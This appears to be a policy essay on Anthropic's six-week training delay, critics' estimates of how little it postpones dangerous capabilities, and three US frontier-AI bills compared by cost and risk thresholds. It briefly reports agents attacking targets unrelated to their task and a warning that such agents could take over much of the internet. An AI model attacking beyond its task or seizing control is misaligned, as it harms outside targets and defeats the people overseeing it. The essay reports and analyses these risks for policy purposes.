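On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei said the company wanted time to make the model's behaviour safer and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

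In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was now helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

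The attack is evidence, and anyone can investigate it, while the damage estimate is a worry about a future system. The estimate has a date and a size, which most warnings lack, but it has no probability, only the word "could". Forecasters can still check part of it. If no system can take over a large simulated network by September 2027, Amodei expected that ability too soon.

Some critics attack Amodei's motives instead. According to Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing'*, Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of an alarmist approach shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers such charges with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that companies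 did not invent the worry for profit, but weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because researchers have predicted AI's progress poorly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a better argument from Amodei's interests. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the company now in the lead should decide how fast everyone develops it. That is a reason to have someone else check the delay, whatever Amodei's motives are.

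The most useful criticism concerns $r$, the share of the danger that the delay removes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Lifland calculates that if the company continued this practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result adds little independent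 support.

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near a cliff and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, he says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

These estimates measure only time, but the delay has other purposes too. Six weeks of work could make the weights much harder to steal without postponing anything. To test whether it did, Anthropic could hire the same outside team to try to steal them before and after the work, and publish both results. One reader of the announcement suspected that the company might have spent those weeks refining finished models anyway, in which case it would have given up little and the delay would have changed little. Anthropic could let its outside evaluators check this against the original training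 schedule.

On present evidence, the delay is easy to justify, because its downsides fall mostly on Anthropic, which can end it at any time. The evidence that it makes anyone safer is much weaker. The evidence supports the far longer pause that Lifland wants even less, since that pause would have much larger downsides and might not work without China. Lifland accepts that China's absence could undermine a pause, and would start with an American one and try to negotiate an international agreement.

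### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What sets it apart | What its supporters need to show |
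|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | That evaluations will change what companies do |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | That the regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones without long delays |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the government can limit how fast abilities grow | That limits will reduce the danger and not just move it abroad |

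Supporters of binding rules offer some evidence for their alarm. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents and the accounts of several whistleblowers, both of which can be investigated (ARI, 2026). But they also wrote that it should now be clear that advanced AI poses substantial catastrophic risks, and the incidents alone don't establish that. They didn't estimate how much of the danger binding standards would remove.

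Opponents who say that rules would slow useful products should also estimate by how many months, and what people would lose from the delay. Congress should judge a bill by its text and not by the reputation of the company behind it, as Anthropic's position shows. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a draft that the company circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

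A measure's threshold also depends on when it starts. Hashim and his colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, they would start at the beginning of 2029, halfway through the four years that the $100 billion claim covers. If the danger were spread evenly over those years, a measure that would have cut the expected loss by 30% would cut it by only 15%, and its threshold would double from 6.7% to 13%.

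Congress has to compare the bills with each other as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that evaluations alone would cost $0.5 billion and remove 15% of the expected loss, while a full approval system would cost $6 billion, including delays, and remove 40%. The evaluations are then worth their cost if the probability of disaster is above 3.3%, and the approval system if it is above 15%. Someone who puts the probability at 18% should still choose the evaluations, because the approval system's extra $5.5 billion removes only another 25 percentage points of the expected loss, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 22%.
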